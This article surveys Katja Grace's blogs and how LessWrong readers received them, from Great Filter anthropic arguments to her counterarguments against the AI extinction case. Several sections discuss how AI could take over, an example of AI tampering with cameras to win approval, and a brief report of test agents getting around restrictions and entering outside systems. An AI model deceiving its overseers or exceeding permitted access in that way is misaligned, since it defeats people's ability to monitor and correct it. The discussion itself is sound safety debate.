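# Katja Grace's blogs and their reception on LessWrong, 2009 to 2026

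## What are Katja Grace's blogs, and how do their posts reach LessWrong?

Katja Grace researches how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect the future. She has also blogged since the late 2000s about AI and many other subjects, including human extinction, procrastination, long covid and seals. Many of her posts also appear on LessWrong, a forum that began in 2009 for people who want to reason better. It has become one of the main places where people argue about the dangers of AI. Readers there have responded to her posts through comments, posts of their own and a yearly vote on the best writing.

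Grace has a science degree from the Australian National University, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Katja Grace*, and on her own website, *Katja Grace*, she mentions studies in human ecology and science communication. She co-founded AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, and became its lead researcher. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she said the project was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, but called it "pretty separate". When AI Impacts researchers can't answer a question directly, such as whether powerful AI will arrive abruptly, they look for smaller questions that can be answered, such as whether Eli Whitney's cotton gin was a large advance over earlier gins. Enough of these answers show how often technologies improve abruptly, which bears on what to expect from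 AI.

### From Meteuphoric to World Spirit Sock Puppet

Meteuphoric, on WordPress, is the oldest of the blogs. Its early essays had titles like "Why do 'respectable' women want dead husbands?" and "When is investment procrastination?", and many of them made an ordinary habit look odd. Grace (2010) also argued there, in *SIA doomsday* on 23 March 2010, that whatever stops civilisations from spreading through space probably still lies ahead of us.

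That argument reached LessWrong by word of mouth. Robin Hanson, the economist behind the blog Overcoming Bias, repeated it there. LessWrong had split off from Overcoming Bias a year earlier. A LessWrong user who had met Grace and told her the model had no flaw then changed their mind and wrote *SIA won't doom you* to explain the mistake.

Her next blog, Worldly Positions, was on Tumblr and had looser subjects. One post uses a sandbox video game to discuss the make-up of the ego. Another moves from warmth and coldness to the sincerity of old advertisements.

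In *Yet another world spirit sock puppet*, dated 25 October 2020 on LessWrong, Grace (2020) announced a third blog, which she had built herself without fully understanding how it worked. She preferred this to not understanding WordPress or Tumblr. She compared it to "not understanding why your cake is still a liquid", and the older kind of confusion to not knowing why a computer won't recognise a printer. She planned to write at World Spirit Sock Puppet from then on and copy suitable posts to the older blogs. It has been her main blog since, and in August 2026 it was still the only one she named on her website.

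Grace also has a Substack edition, World Spirit Sock Stack. She later imported the Worldly Positions archive into it because Tumblr made visitors log in to browse old posts. She says Substack also published her unfinished drafts, the worst of which she considered bad poetry, and she rushed to take them down.

World Spirit Sock Puppet opened without a comment section, and Grace asked anyone with views on the matter to tweet at her. For a while, the obvious place to reply was therefore the crosspost, the copy of each blog post that LessWrong makes automatically. LessWrong labeled the announcement of the new blog "Meteuphoric", which suggests that its software was still reading the old blog's feed. By February 2021, the label on her posts was "World Spirit Sock Puppet".

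Because copying is automatic, every blog post reaches LessWrong, whether or not it suits the site. A new post on LessWrong starts in a category called "personal blog", where people may write about whatever they like, and moderators can move it to the front page if it meets their criteria. Some of Grace's posts on AI also appear on the Alignment Forum, which is for AI alignment research and restricts who may post. Everything on that forum also appears on LessWrong, so a post there reaches both specialists and general readers.

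Her LessWrong account, KatjaGrace, also carries posts from AI Impacts, which has its own site, wiki and blog. These posts draw on the project's research, such as its study of sudden jumps in past technologies. The two sources sometimes overlap. Grace told Hear This Idea that "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case", her list of holes in the argument that AI will destroy humanity, grew out of an effort to write careful wiki pages. She put the "more spicy and interesting bits" into a blog post first, partly to get feedback. The post went fairly well, but she still hadn't finished the wiki pages at the time of the interview.

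### Karma, comments and the Annual Review

Karma and comments are two of LessWrong's three rough measures of how readers received a post. Users vote posts and comments up or down, and the karma score is the sum of those votes, with more weight given to votes from users who have more karma. Karma is the quickest measure, since most of it arrives within days. Comments take more effort to write and read, and a long thread can indicate either admiration or an argument.

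The Annual Review is deliberately slower. Each winter, users judge which posts that are at least a year old have held up. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, all 5,330 posts published on LessWrong in 2022 were eligible for preliminary votes in the first phase, and 579 received them. The 363 posts with at least two votes went on to the second phase, in which users write reviews. Only posts with at least one review could enter the final vote, which left 168, about 3% of the year's posts.

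In the final phase, a voter can mark a post as good (+1), important (+4) or extremely important (+9), or vote against it. Each voter has a budget of 500 points, and the software scales down the votes of anyone who overspends. The 2022 Review had 333 voters, up from 59 in the first Review, which covered posts from 2018, but their 5,007 votes came to only about thirty per post. The voters are mostly regulars, and users with at least 100 karma cast nine-tenths of the votes. From the following year, the organisers also weighted each person's votes by their voting strength on the site.

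The published lists start at zero, so a post's rank is one higher than its item number. "Let's think about slowing down AI", Grace's case for taking delay seriously, is item 3 for 2022 and came fourth. "Counterarguments" is item 17 and came eighteenth.

### Seals, an alphabet and long covid

A very short post illustrates this process. On 2 February 2021, Grace published *Elephant seal 2* (Grace, 2021), which has two photographs of elephant seals. It followed "Elephant seal", a single photograph, which one reader had criticized in a mock review because the animal claimed to be an elephant with only a long nose as evidence.

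Readers responded to the sequel with the same mock seriousness. Yoav Ravid wrote that seeing the subject from two perspectives had increased their confidence in the earlier work. A user called Coafos went through LessWrong's standard questions for reviewers one by one. Coafos answered that the post makes accurate claims, since the title promises elephant seals and there are two pictures of them, but that it doesn't carve reality at the joints, because seals have no joints. Coafos's evidence for this was having handled a soft toy seal. Another user, nim, noticed the marking "RN2" on the flank of the seal in the second picture and wondered how anyone could tell from two photographs whether they show the same animal.

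The post had 59 points when an archive saved the page, and Coafos's review had 55. Coafos's joke review also made the post eligible for the final vote, which is only open to posts with a review. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, added a second review, pleading that the first seal post had barely missed the printed book of the year's best posts and that this was the last chance. In *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, "Elephant seal 2" is 38th of 149. Grace's theoretical essay of the same year on coherence arguments and whether AI systems will pursue goals is 123rd. Posts received about nineteen votes each that year, so a few dozen people in a good mood could produce such a result, and the 85-place gap shouldn't be read as a judgment of the theory.

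*A to Z of things* (2023) is also whimsical, but it is about an alphabet book that Grace made. She wanted a book for her friends' baby and found none on Amazon that she could fully endorse. When a teacher introduced her class to positive and negative feedback loops at sixteen, she had thought the idea so obvious, once seen, that a two-year-old could learn it. Her book has photographs for levers, markets, experiments, feedback loops and reference classes. A reference class is the group of cases you compare a new case with when you make a prediction. Its photograph shows one seal far bigger than the others, so that a parent can ask whether "seals" or "things that weigh half a ton" is the better guide to the big one. Grace reported that the baby liked the donkey best. She released the book as a file to send to a copy shop, and advised asking for card strong enough to withstand a child's bite.

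One reader was bothered that sheep, rather than crops, represented "agriculture". Another made a Finnish edition, from *avaruus* (space) to *ötökkä* (bug), for friends with young Finnish-speaking children. It had no title or author, so that the children would have a mysterious book on the shelf. That reader gave the original +9 in the Review, the highest possible mark, but admitted they couldn't say exactly why. The book ranked 137th among the posts of 2023. That a stranger printed their own version is probably better evidence of the post's effect than its rank.

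*Long covid: probably worth avoiding* is an argument about a practical decision for which the evidence was poor. Grace published it on 16 January 2022, as the omicron variant was spreading. Her friends were reasoning that avoiding infection now was not worth much, because they would catch covid eventually and long covid was probably not that bad. She gave eighteen lettered considerations against this, most of them about how bad long covid is. She cited a Norwegian study of 70,000 people in which 10.2% of mild cases had fatigue and 9.2% had brain fog, each at least five percentage points above the comparison group, and an estimate that about 1% of infected working-age Americans were out of work because of long covid. The last few considerations concern timing. She argued that if half your friends are about to catch the virus, you can wait three months and learn a great deal from how they get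 on.

Her most interesting argument concerns a French study that found long covid had almost no connection with antibody test results but a clear one with believing one had had covid. Many people took this to mean that the illness was psychosomatic. Grace pointed out that illness also causes beliefs. Suppose that, of a thousand people, 100 catch covid and ten of those get long covid. Another 100 get a different illness that looks like long covid, and conclude that they must have had covid without noticing. Then 110 people think they have long covid, but only ten of them ever had the virus. That is 9%, less than the 10% of the whole population who caught it, even though the virus gave ten people long covid.

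The arithmetic only works if none of the second hundred also caught covid. If the other illnesses were equally common in infected and uninfected people, the figure would be nearer 17%, so the link would be weak but still there. The general point holds, but it also counts against the rest of her post, because in her own example ten out of eleven people who report long covid have something else, and several of her alarming figures come from self-reports. One commenter bluntly raised a version of this problem, writing that Grace was the sort of person who would believe in long covid even in a world where it was entirely psychosomatic, and that she had not applied the lesson of the French study to her other sections. Grace agreed that she was more likely than average to worry about psychosomatic things and was probably biased in that direction. She said she had not meant the list to be unbiased,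 then argued the details.

One reader, who had been about 70% confident that omicron was not worth worrying about for the recently vaccinated, lowered that to about 45%. Another corrected Grace on deaths, which had risen significantly only among people over 45. A moderator put the long covid post on the front page despite the site's usual policy on covid, calling it high-effort and high-quality while noting that commenters had raised questions about bias.

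The most thorough answer came from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who took Grace's list as the best available case for worry in *The Long Long Covid Post* and replied to it item by item. Zvi argued that the anecdotes and surveys prove long covid exists but are little help in estimating how common it is. Grace had also cited, with some doubts, a review of 81 studies that did not require the studies to have control groups. To show why control groups matter, Zvi ran a quick Twitter poll, in which 29% of people who had had covid reported fatigue, brain fog, poor memory or shortness of breath, as did 27% of people who had not. A Twitter poll is weak evidence, but this result would be unlikely if covid doubled the rate of these symptoms. Zvi put the chance of serious, life-changing long covid for a healthy, non-elderly person who caught omicron at about 1 in 500, and thought that prolonged precautions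 would do more harm than the disease.

When an archive saved the list of that year's posts, the long covid post had 88 comments on LessWrong and 127 points, more than twice the score of the seals post. It never reached the final vote because it had no reviews.

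## How did Grace forecast the future, from the Great Filter to AI progress?

Grace's first well-known forecast was about human extinction. It started from the observation that the universe has a great many planets and has had billions of years to fill up, yet nobody has found a sign of a civilisation spreading through space. Robin Hanson calls whatever makes this so rare the Great Filter. A lifeless planet has to produce a molecule that copies itself, then simple cells, complex cells, many-celled animals and tool users with big brains, who then have to reach other stars. Nearly every planet fails somewhere along this path. We have already been lucky if the hard steps are behind us, but we will probably fail if they are still ahead.

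This is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in an essay quoted in *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, hoped that probes would find Mars sterile. Fossils there would suggest that the early steps are easy and that more of the filter comes later.

### Why SIA puts the filter ahead of us

In her March 2010 post, Grace argued that our own existence is already evidence of this kind. She used the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), a rule for reasoning from the fact that you exist. Under SIA, a hypothesis becomes more likely in proportion to how many observers in your situation it implies.

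Suppose there are a million planets, and exactly one colonises space. With an early filter, only one planet reaches our stage, and it goes on to colonise. With a late filter, a thousand planets reach our stage and 999 of them fail. If you start with even odds, SIA multiplies the odds of the late filter by a thousand, because a thousand times as many civilisations are in our position. Its probability rises from 1/2 to 1000/1001, and the chance that our own civilisation fails rises from about 50% to 99.8%. Even someone who initially gave the late filter a 1% chance would have to raise that to 91%.

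In *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*, Brian Tomasik, a writer on ethics and the far future, raised a version of the worry that merely existing can't be such strong evidence. He argued that we know not only that we are at a human stage of development, but also our planet's mass, chemistry and history. Only one planet in our region of the universe fits that description, however many aliens there are, so the number of aliens shouldn't matter.

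Tomasik later withdrew the objection, using an example with four planets. If an early filter leaves life on one of the four and a late filter leaves life on all of them, the chance that Earth has life is 1/4 with the early filter and 1 with the late one. Tomasik had mistakenly assumed that Earth has life in both cases, so the fact that it does could not count as evidence. I think this example is the easiest way to see why the argument has some force, because it compares how well the two hypotheses predict a known fact.

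The main rival to SIA is the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if drawn at random from a reference class of actual observers. SSA favours the hypothesis under which a larger share of that class is in your situation, so the answer depends on who is in the class. If it contains only people at our stage, the share is 100% under both hypotheses and the odds stay even. But the class could also include people who come later. If the planet that colonises space goes on to have a thousand times as many people as a planet has at our stage, then 1 person in 1,001 lives at our stage with an early filter, compared with 1,000 in 2,000 with a late one. SSA then gives the late filter a probability of 99.8%, almost the same as SIA.

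Grace worked through these cases in her honours thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), which she summarised in her blog post *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*. She also considered reference classes that include earlier creatures. A hard step between them and us would make people at our stage a tiny share of the class, so SSA lowers the probability of such a step. A third rule, full non-indexical conditioning, weights each hypothesis by the chance that someone has exactly your experiences. It generally agrees with SIA, since that chance rises with the number of people.

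Grace concluded that we should expect a larger filter ahead even before philosophers settle which rule is right. This is slightly too strong, because the narrowest reference class produces no shift, and she acknowledges in her thesis abstract that SSA gives different results with some parameters.

People often use SIA to escape the older Doomsday Argument, in which SSA favours a short future for humanity because your place in the order of births is less surprising if few people come after you. SIA favours larger populations by exactly enough to cancel this. Grace explained in *SIA and the Two Dimensional Doomsday Argument* why SIA doesn't provide the same escape from the Great Filter argument. SSA divides the number of people in your position by the total population, and SIA multiplies the result by that total, which leaves the number of people in your position. In the Doomsday Argument that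 number is always 1, because only one person has your birth rank however long humanity lasts. With the filter, the number varies. In the example above, 1/1,001 times 1,001 is 1, and 1,000/2,000 times 2,000 is 1,000, which brings back the thousand-to-one odds.

### Very bad news?

Hanson called his post on the argument "Very Bad News" and suggested putting a lot of resources into preventing possible late filters. Wei Dai, who works on decision theory, objected to the title in *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*. Dai imagined a powerful being that will toss a coin and wipe out humanity if it lands heads, and that lets you choose whether it tosses the coin in a minute or in five years. Dai argued that five years is the better choice, since everyone gets to live longer. By the same reasoning, a universe with late filters has more life in it than one with early filters, so Dai asked why we should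 be sad to learn that we live in one.

One commenter replied that a late toss is better than an early toss, but an early toss that has already come up tails is better than either. We know we survived the early steps, so learning that the dangerous ones are still to come is bad news for us, even if the universe as a whole is better for it. Dai conceded that the claim might reflect confusion about what "bad news" is for. The dispute made little practical difference. Dai thought Hanson's spending could be justified anyway, because more copies of us live in universes with late filters, where the spending would help.

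Stuart Armstrong's objection in *SIA won't doom you* was more serious because it was about whether the argument works at all. Part of his objection was that the result depends on the starting probabilities. Armstrong imagined two worlds with early filters and two with late ones, and in each pair one world had twice as many civilisations at our level as the other. If all four worlds are equally likely, SIA favours the world with more such civilisations in each pair but doesn't change the odds of an early versus a late filter. With another set of starting probabilities, the probability of an early filter rises from 10% to about 12%.

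The arithmetic is right. SIA shifts the odds according to the average number of civilisations at our stage under each hypothesis, and Armstrong chose worlds in which a late filter doesn't raise that average. But this requires the early-filter worlds to be bigger. To cancel the shift in the million-planet example, you would have to expect about a thousand times as many planets if the filter is early, and it's hard to see why the number of planets should depend on which step of evolution is difficult. A commenter made much the same point. Grace replied that, for any given size of world, SIA favours a late filter, and that the same device could block ordinary inferences. For example, drawing a ball numbered 17 should favour an urn with only odd numbers over a mixed one, unless you assume that someone drew twice as many balls from the mixed urn.

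Armstrong's other objection, about time, is harder to dismiss. A civilisation that arose two thousand years after its galaxy formed would have no reason to suspect a filter, because no others would have had time to appear, whereas a trillion years of silence would be overwhelming evidence for one. We know roughly how old our galaxy is, so when applying SIA we should count only civilisations at our level at around the present time. Even if there are many of these, there may not have been many earlier ones, and only the earlier ones have had time to fail. SIA also strongly favours a world in which life takes billions of years to get going everywhere, nothing ever stops it, and the galaxy is now full of civilisations about as advanced as ours.

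SIA favours that world even more than the late-filter world. If all million planets are at our stage right now, SIA gives their world a thousand times the boost that it gives the late-filter world with its thousand civilisations. The late-filter world is still more likely if such a coincidence is much less than a thousandth as likely to begin with, and it probably is. Planets formed at very different times, and a civilisation even a million years ahead of us, which is very little on this scale, could already have spread a long way. One commenter called Armstrong's escape route "a little desperate". Grace answered that timing makes no difference if the proportions of civilisations in early- and late-filter worlds stay the same over time, as her simple model assumes. Armstrong didn't think the argument was nonsense, and expected that SIA would turn out to raise the chance of doom slightly.

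Another commenter, Tim Tyler, complained that none of this was about doomsday. A filter only has to stop a civilisation from spreading through the galaxy, which could happen if people lost interest in having children or leaving home. Others doubted that this could stop everyone from spreading, since even a small group that wanted to expand would eventually outnumber the rest.

### Are we alone, or in a simulation?

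Sandberg and colleagues later argued in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" (2018) that there may be no paradox to explain. According to *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, they suggested that our uncertainty about how often life begins spans more than 200 orders of magnitude. Anyone that uncertain should already have thought it quite likely that we are alone, so an empty sky is only weak evidence of danger ahead.

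A LessWrong commenter's example shows how much depends on SIA. The commenter assigned a 70% chance to intelligence being rare, 20% to it being common and visible, 5% to it being common but hidden, and 5% to it being common but self-destructive. We see no other intelligence in the sky, which rules out the visible kind but raises the chance of widespread self-destruction only to 6.25%. After applying SIA, the chance that intelligence is rare falls to almost zero, and the chance of self-destruction rises to 50%.

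But SIA also favours worlds where somebody runs enormous numbers of simulations of people like us, since these contain far more observers in our situation than any collection of planets. At least one civilisation has to survive long enough to build the computers, so the filter can't stop everyone. The simulation hypothesis therefore weakens Grace's conclusion. A comment on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, which models civilisations that expand through space, reports a similar result: SIA doesn't imply doom once the model includes simulations. This seems to me the most damaging reply, because it relies on SIA, as Grace's argument does, and applies it to simulations too. Someone could still keep her conclusion by ruling out such simulations, but they would have to be extremely confident, because the simulations would contain so many observers.

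### Would AI explain an empty sky?

Grace argued in 2010 that advanced AI is a poor candidate for a future Great Filter, meaning something ahead of us that destroys nearly every civilisation. An AI that destroyed its makers and then consumed everything within reach would spread through space, so we would expect to see the results or not to be here at all. The AI would have replaced one expanding civilisation with another, which doesn't explain why we see none.

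She concluded that, under SIA, AI is less of a concern relative to other existential risks than people would otherwise think. The argument raises the probability of disasters that leave no signs visible from other star systems, but it gives no reason to think that building AI is safe.

People still suggest that AI is the filter. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) describes a paper by the astronomer Michael Garrett, which proposes that advanced AI limits the lifetime of technological civilisations. This would answer Grace only if the AI died with its makers, stayed at home, or expanded at almost the speed of light. In the last case, we would get hardly any warning before it arrived. A commenter on Dai's post suggested that civilisations in general might expand this fast, but had to add that we live in one of the few regions they haven't reached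 yet.

### Looking for sudden jumps

Grace's later forecasting relied much more on history and on asking people. From September 2014 until the following spring, she ran a weekly reading group on LessWrong for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Each week she summarized a short part of the book and added notes, questions and ideas for further research. One of the book's central questions was how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that happens suddenly, people will have little time to notice and fix problems.

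The discontinuities project at AI Impacts approached this question by studying other technologies. Its main authors were Grace, Richard Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo, according to AI Impacts (2020), and the trends they wrote up that year included bridge spans, book production, chess programs and the effect of penicillin on syphilis. For each trend, they collected the best results over time and calculated how fast the record had been improving. They then measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by one unit a year, a sudden rise of 120 units would be a discontinuity of about 120 years.

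Grace reported the results on LessWrong in "Discontinuous progress in history: an update" (2020). Across 37 trends, the team found ten events that clearly produced more than a century of progress at once. One was the first nuclear weapons, whose gain in energy released per unit of weight equaled roughly seven thousand years of earlier progress in explosives. But they were not clearly a jump in energy per dollar, so whether a technology arrives abruptly can depend on what you measure.

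The team found ten large jumps in 37 trends, but it had looked where people suspected jumps would be. The results are therefore better evidence that such jumps happen than of how often they happen. They also don't show whether AI resembles explosives or one of the many technologies that improved steadily.

Readers nominated 400 posts for LessWrong's 2020 Review, according to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, and 121 reached the final vote. *2020 Review Article*, a digest of posts that received enough votes, included the discontinuities work as an example of how history can ground people's models of the future. Under current events, it also listed Grace's photograph of an elephant seal.

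### Asking AI researchers

Grace has also led surveys of AI researchers, which she discussed in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP. The paper on the first survey, from 2016, became one of the most discussed scientific papers of 2017. The survey's 352 respondents gave, on average, a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years.

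A much larger survey in late 2023 had 2,778 respondents. Their combined forecast put the 50% date at 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

The main complaint is that researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to spend time on a survey about its future. Only about 15% of the researchers whom the team contacted took part in 2023. The team tried to reduce this problem by paying respondents and revealing little about the subject in the invitation, which should help but can't show what the other 85% think. In the worst case, if none of them would have given extinction-level outcomes a 10% chance, the share of all contacted researchers who did so would be about 6%, which is a small minority but still surprisingly many for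 experts judging their own field.

The survey's answers also seem inconsistent, which is another reason for caution. The 50% date was 2047 for machines being able to do every task, but 2116 for every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled forecast, a problem that a higher response rate wouldn't fix.

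## Where does Grace find the case for AI extinction risk weak, and how did readers answer?

Surveys can show how many AI researchers worry about extinction, but not whether they have good reasons to. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) set out the usual argument for worrying in three steps and listed the holes she saw in each. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent loss.

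The argument has three steps. First, AI systems more capable than any human will probably be goal-directed, meaning that they tend to choose actions to bring about particular outcomes. Second, their goals will probably be bad, so a future shaped by them would be worth about as little to us as an empty universe. Third, such systems could take control of the future from humans, so the future will probably be bad.

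Grace guessed that enough of the open questions might turn out badly to make AI x-risk a reasonable concern, but she didn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. That December she argued for considering a slowdown in AI despite these doubts.

The list appeared on LessWrong on 14 October 2022 and got the second-highest score of any post that month. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, showed the post with 371 points and 124 comments in April 2025, and 379 points and 126 comments in September 2026.

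### Will AI systems have goals?

People expect goal-directed AI because it would be useful, so companies will want to build it, and because training might produce it by accident. A more theoretical reason comes from coherence arguments, which Grace had defended a year earlier.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) explains that, according to these arguments, an entity whose preferences break the rules of expected utility theory can end up losing things it values for nothing. Following the rules means acting as if you gave every outcome a consistent numerical value and chose the option with the highest value on average.

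In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) described an assistant program that buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. By the program's criteria, each change was an improvement, but you now pay $6 a week for less than you had at $5, because you can't go to the morning classes or use the gym during the day.

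Some people concluded that a very intelligent AI would fix such mistakes and end up single-mindedly pursuing some goal. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that twitches on the floor is coherent if its utility function ranks that exact series of twitches highest. So coherence alone doesn't imply that a system will gather resources or do anything else alarming.

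Grace accepted the logic but thought it missed the point, because a pressure can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. She also argued that coherence depends on what is happening inside a system. Two parked cars can look the same from outside when the couple in one is happy to sit there and the couple in the other can't agree on whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, but the second car is more likely to drive off eventually. Similarly, an AI with conflicting preferences has a reason to settle the conflict, as do its makers. It will probably end up wanting roughly what it wanted before and wasting less effort, which makes it more goal-directed. It is much less likely to end up wanting a particular series of twitches.

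Grace didn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure to become coherent is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still aren't.

Shah replied that Grace had mistaken the post's target, which was the claim that intelligence alone implies caring about something. Shah questioned whether GPT-3, then a leading language model, cared about anything. Grace suggested separating systems that weakly have goals from those that pursue them consistently and effectively. Coherence might push a system from the first kind towards the second, but it can't give goals to a system that has none. Shah basically agreed. Rob Bensinger, a commenter, proposed replacing "imply" in the title of Shah's post with "entail", since people often use "imply" to mean "make likely". The AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page now lists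 the post as "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior".

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, raised an objection that was harder to settle, comparing utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when the number reaches zero. You could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they take too much damage, but you still wouldn't know what health points are in a human body. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that such theorems would still greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said he wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by maximising its health points.

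Grace's argument relies on preferences that exist inside a system, separately from its behaviour, but Ngo pointed out that her footnote on what counts as a preference falls back on behaviour. This is a real problem for her argument. The example of the couples in the cars is easy to understand because we already know what people are like inside. The post had 91 points and finished far behind the seals post in the Annual Review.

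In *Counterarguments*, Grace argued that uncertainty about this pressure weakens the case for x-risk. "Goal-directed" can describe many kinds of system, and the kind that companies want may not try to control the universe. She imagined a world where some AI systems direct traffic, others try to win elections for the Democrats, and one tries to make Walmart as profitable as possible. The Walmart system makes plans and forecasts, much as a good executive would, but it doesn't invent a technology for manipulating everyone's brains, because it is only behaving like someone who is trying to make Walmart profitable.

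Five days after the list reached LessWrong, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that whether an AI does anything odd depends on how hard its task is. An AI can drive a car across town in ordinary ways. But if all of humanity currently can't achieve something, a system that reliably achieves it almost has to find new and strange ways of doing so. They expected most of these ways to involve steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes tasks harder. An AI that is good at placing political advertisements might be harmless, but once the other party has one too, winning the election requires something more powerful.

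Jenner and Treutlein made a good point about difficulty, but a hard problem doesn't always need a dangerous solution. AlphaFold, for example, predicted protein shapes far better than earlier methods had, without manipulating anyone. Jenner and Treutlein agreed that safe solutions should exist, but said we don't know how to make AI systems stick to them when the objective is hard enough.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 makes Grace's calm world look less likely. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so they can pursue an outcome through many setbacks. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that agents under test had sometimes got around restrictions or entered real outside systems while pursuing their tasks. Those are the kinds of strange routes that Jenner and Treutlein had in mind. But these agents were mostly working on assigned tasks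 over hours or days, so their behaviour is weaker evidence for lasting goals of their own, which many versions of the extinction argument rely on.

### Would their goals be bad?

The second step often relies on the idea that human value is fragile. If an AI learned nearly everything we care about but missed one important part, such as our dislike of boredom, it might create a future we would find worthless.

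Grace pointed out that you could say the same about human faces. A face without a nose looks wrong, but AI systems that learn to generate faces usually don't leave out the nose. They learn the whole complicated pattern from examples, and perhaps they could learn human values in the same way.

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied on Twitter: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". A reader then took the most typical face from an image generator, and it looked like an ordinary human. Others thought this was the wrong test, because a generator produces examples that resemble the ones it learned from, whereas an AI pursuing a goal looks for whatever gets the highest score. The image that a face detector scores highest tends not to look like a face at all. One commenter compared this to writing a really good essay, which requires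 knowing what makes an essay good rather than what a typical essay looks like.

The face example therefore shows that AI can learn a complicated human concept, but not that the concept would stay accurate under a powerful search for the highest score. Whether it needs to depends on the kind of AI people build. A system that does roughly what a decent person would do needs a good model of typical behaviour, while a system that maximises a learned score needs the score to be right even in very strange situations. So the dispute about faces depends partly on the earlier one about goal-directedness.

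Several readers said the problem had always been whether AI would care about human values, since a superintelligent AI would obviously understand them. Others thought this made the older arguments sound better than they were. One quoted a 2008 essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, used training a neural network on winning and losing chess moves as an example of a naive hope. AlphaZero later learned to play chess in roughly this way. The distinction between understanding and caring still matters, but it was less clear in 2008 that AI would learn complicated human concepts before it became dangerous.

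Grace also doubted that small differences in values would be catastrophic, since people's values differ and most of us don't think a future run by somebody else would be worthless. Jenner and Treutlein agreed that some small differences are harmless. Suppose the AI's score for every possible outcome is within ε of that outcome's true value. The AI can overrate the outcome it chooses by at most ε and underrate the best outcome by at most ε, so its choice is at most 2ε worse than the best.

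They were worried about a score that is almost right in ordinary situations and terribly wrong in a few others. For example, an AI that learned its goals from human approval could score very well by tampering with all the cameras so that everything looks fine to the people watching. More training examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because people would approve of those scenes too. People with different values would presumably all hate to be fooled like this, so their ability to live with each other's values is little comfort.

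Grace also suggested that AI systems might care only about the near future, which would give them less reason to seize power. Jenner and Treutlein answered that an AI whose goals extend only a few years ahead would still have enough reason if it could take over the world within a year, and they thought it would need less time than that. But this answer depends on the last step of the argument, that AI could take over at all, so someone who doubts that step has no reason to accept it.

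### Could they overpower us?

Grace thought that humans are powerful largely because we share discoveries and accumulate them over generations. A single human isn't very powerful. She therefore disagreed with how people often introduce AI risk, which is to say that humans dominate other animals because we are smarter, so something smarter than us would dominate humans. An AI smarter than any one person would still face billions of people, with all their tools and institutions.

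Grace thought that people working with AI tools that have no goals might keep up with AI agents, and might refuse to trust the agents with much power. She also thought that some tasks may leave little room to improve on human performance, and that for many goals, taking over the world may not be worth the effort. She noted that nobody knows how fast AI would improve or how much thinking it would add to the world.

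Her final objection was that the whole argument seems to apply to corporations too. They can do things no individual can, and they pursue goals that often differ from what is good for people. But few people think corporations are overwhelmingly likely to destroy humanity.

Jenner and Treutlein replied that the first AI to surpass an individual human doesn't have to be the dangerous one. They argued that people will keep building more capable systems to do harder things, such as preventing all diseases, and eventually one will be able to overpower us. Corporations are different, they said, because they are made of people, who are hard to coordinate and can't be scaled up the way AI can.

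Grace's argument here also drew disagreement from a commenter who found her first two sets of objections fairly convincing and put the chance of doom at around 45%. They imagined a clever human who never gets bored or tired, has no ethical intuitions and thinks a thousand times faster. Even if no more insightful than other people, this person could do a year's thinking in less than nine hours.

Another commenter answered Jenner and Treutlein with a comparison to soldiers. In the sixteenth century, 168 Spanish soldiers began the conquest of the Inca Empire, and far fewer modern soldiers could probably have done it. Still, no soldier today can conquer the world alone, because other people have modern weapons too. Similarly, the capability an AI needs to take over may keep rising as humans learn to control AI and use some systems to watch others, provided the systems don't join forces against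 us.

One of the reply's two authors admitted they hadn't addressed this well. This author said humans might not have time to adapt if AI improved very quickly. Even if it improved slowly, people might own the whole economy on paper but find it harder and harder to get what they wanted. The commenter wasn't sure this would be worse than today, since large companies already outwit us fairly often and life is still much better than in the Stone Age.

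Another reader, who put the risk at 80%, questioned what Grace's hopeful scenarios would prove. For each gap, she had described a world in which that gap turns out to matter. The reader suggested asking what could still prevent lasting safety in each of those worlds. In the world with the well-behaved Walmart system, for example, someone could still build a more ruthless one the following year.

Safety can come gradually. A commenter on the reply post pointed out that the total risk can stay limited if the yearly risk falls fast enough. If it were 1% this year and halved every year after that, the total would never reach 2%. Jenner and Treutlein accepted this as a weakness in their post.

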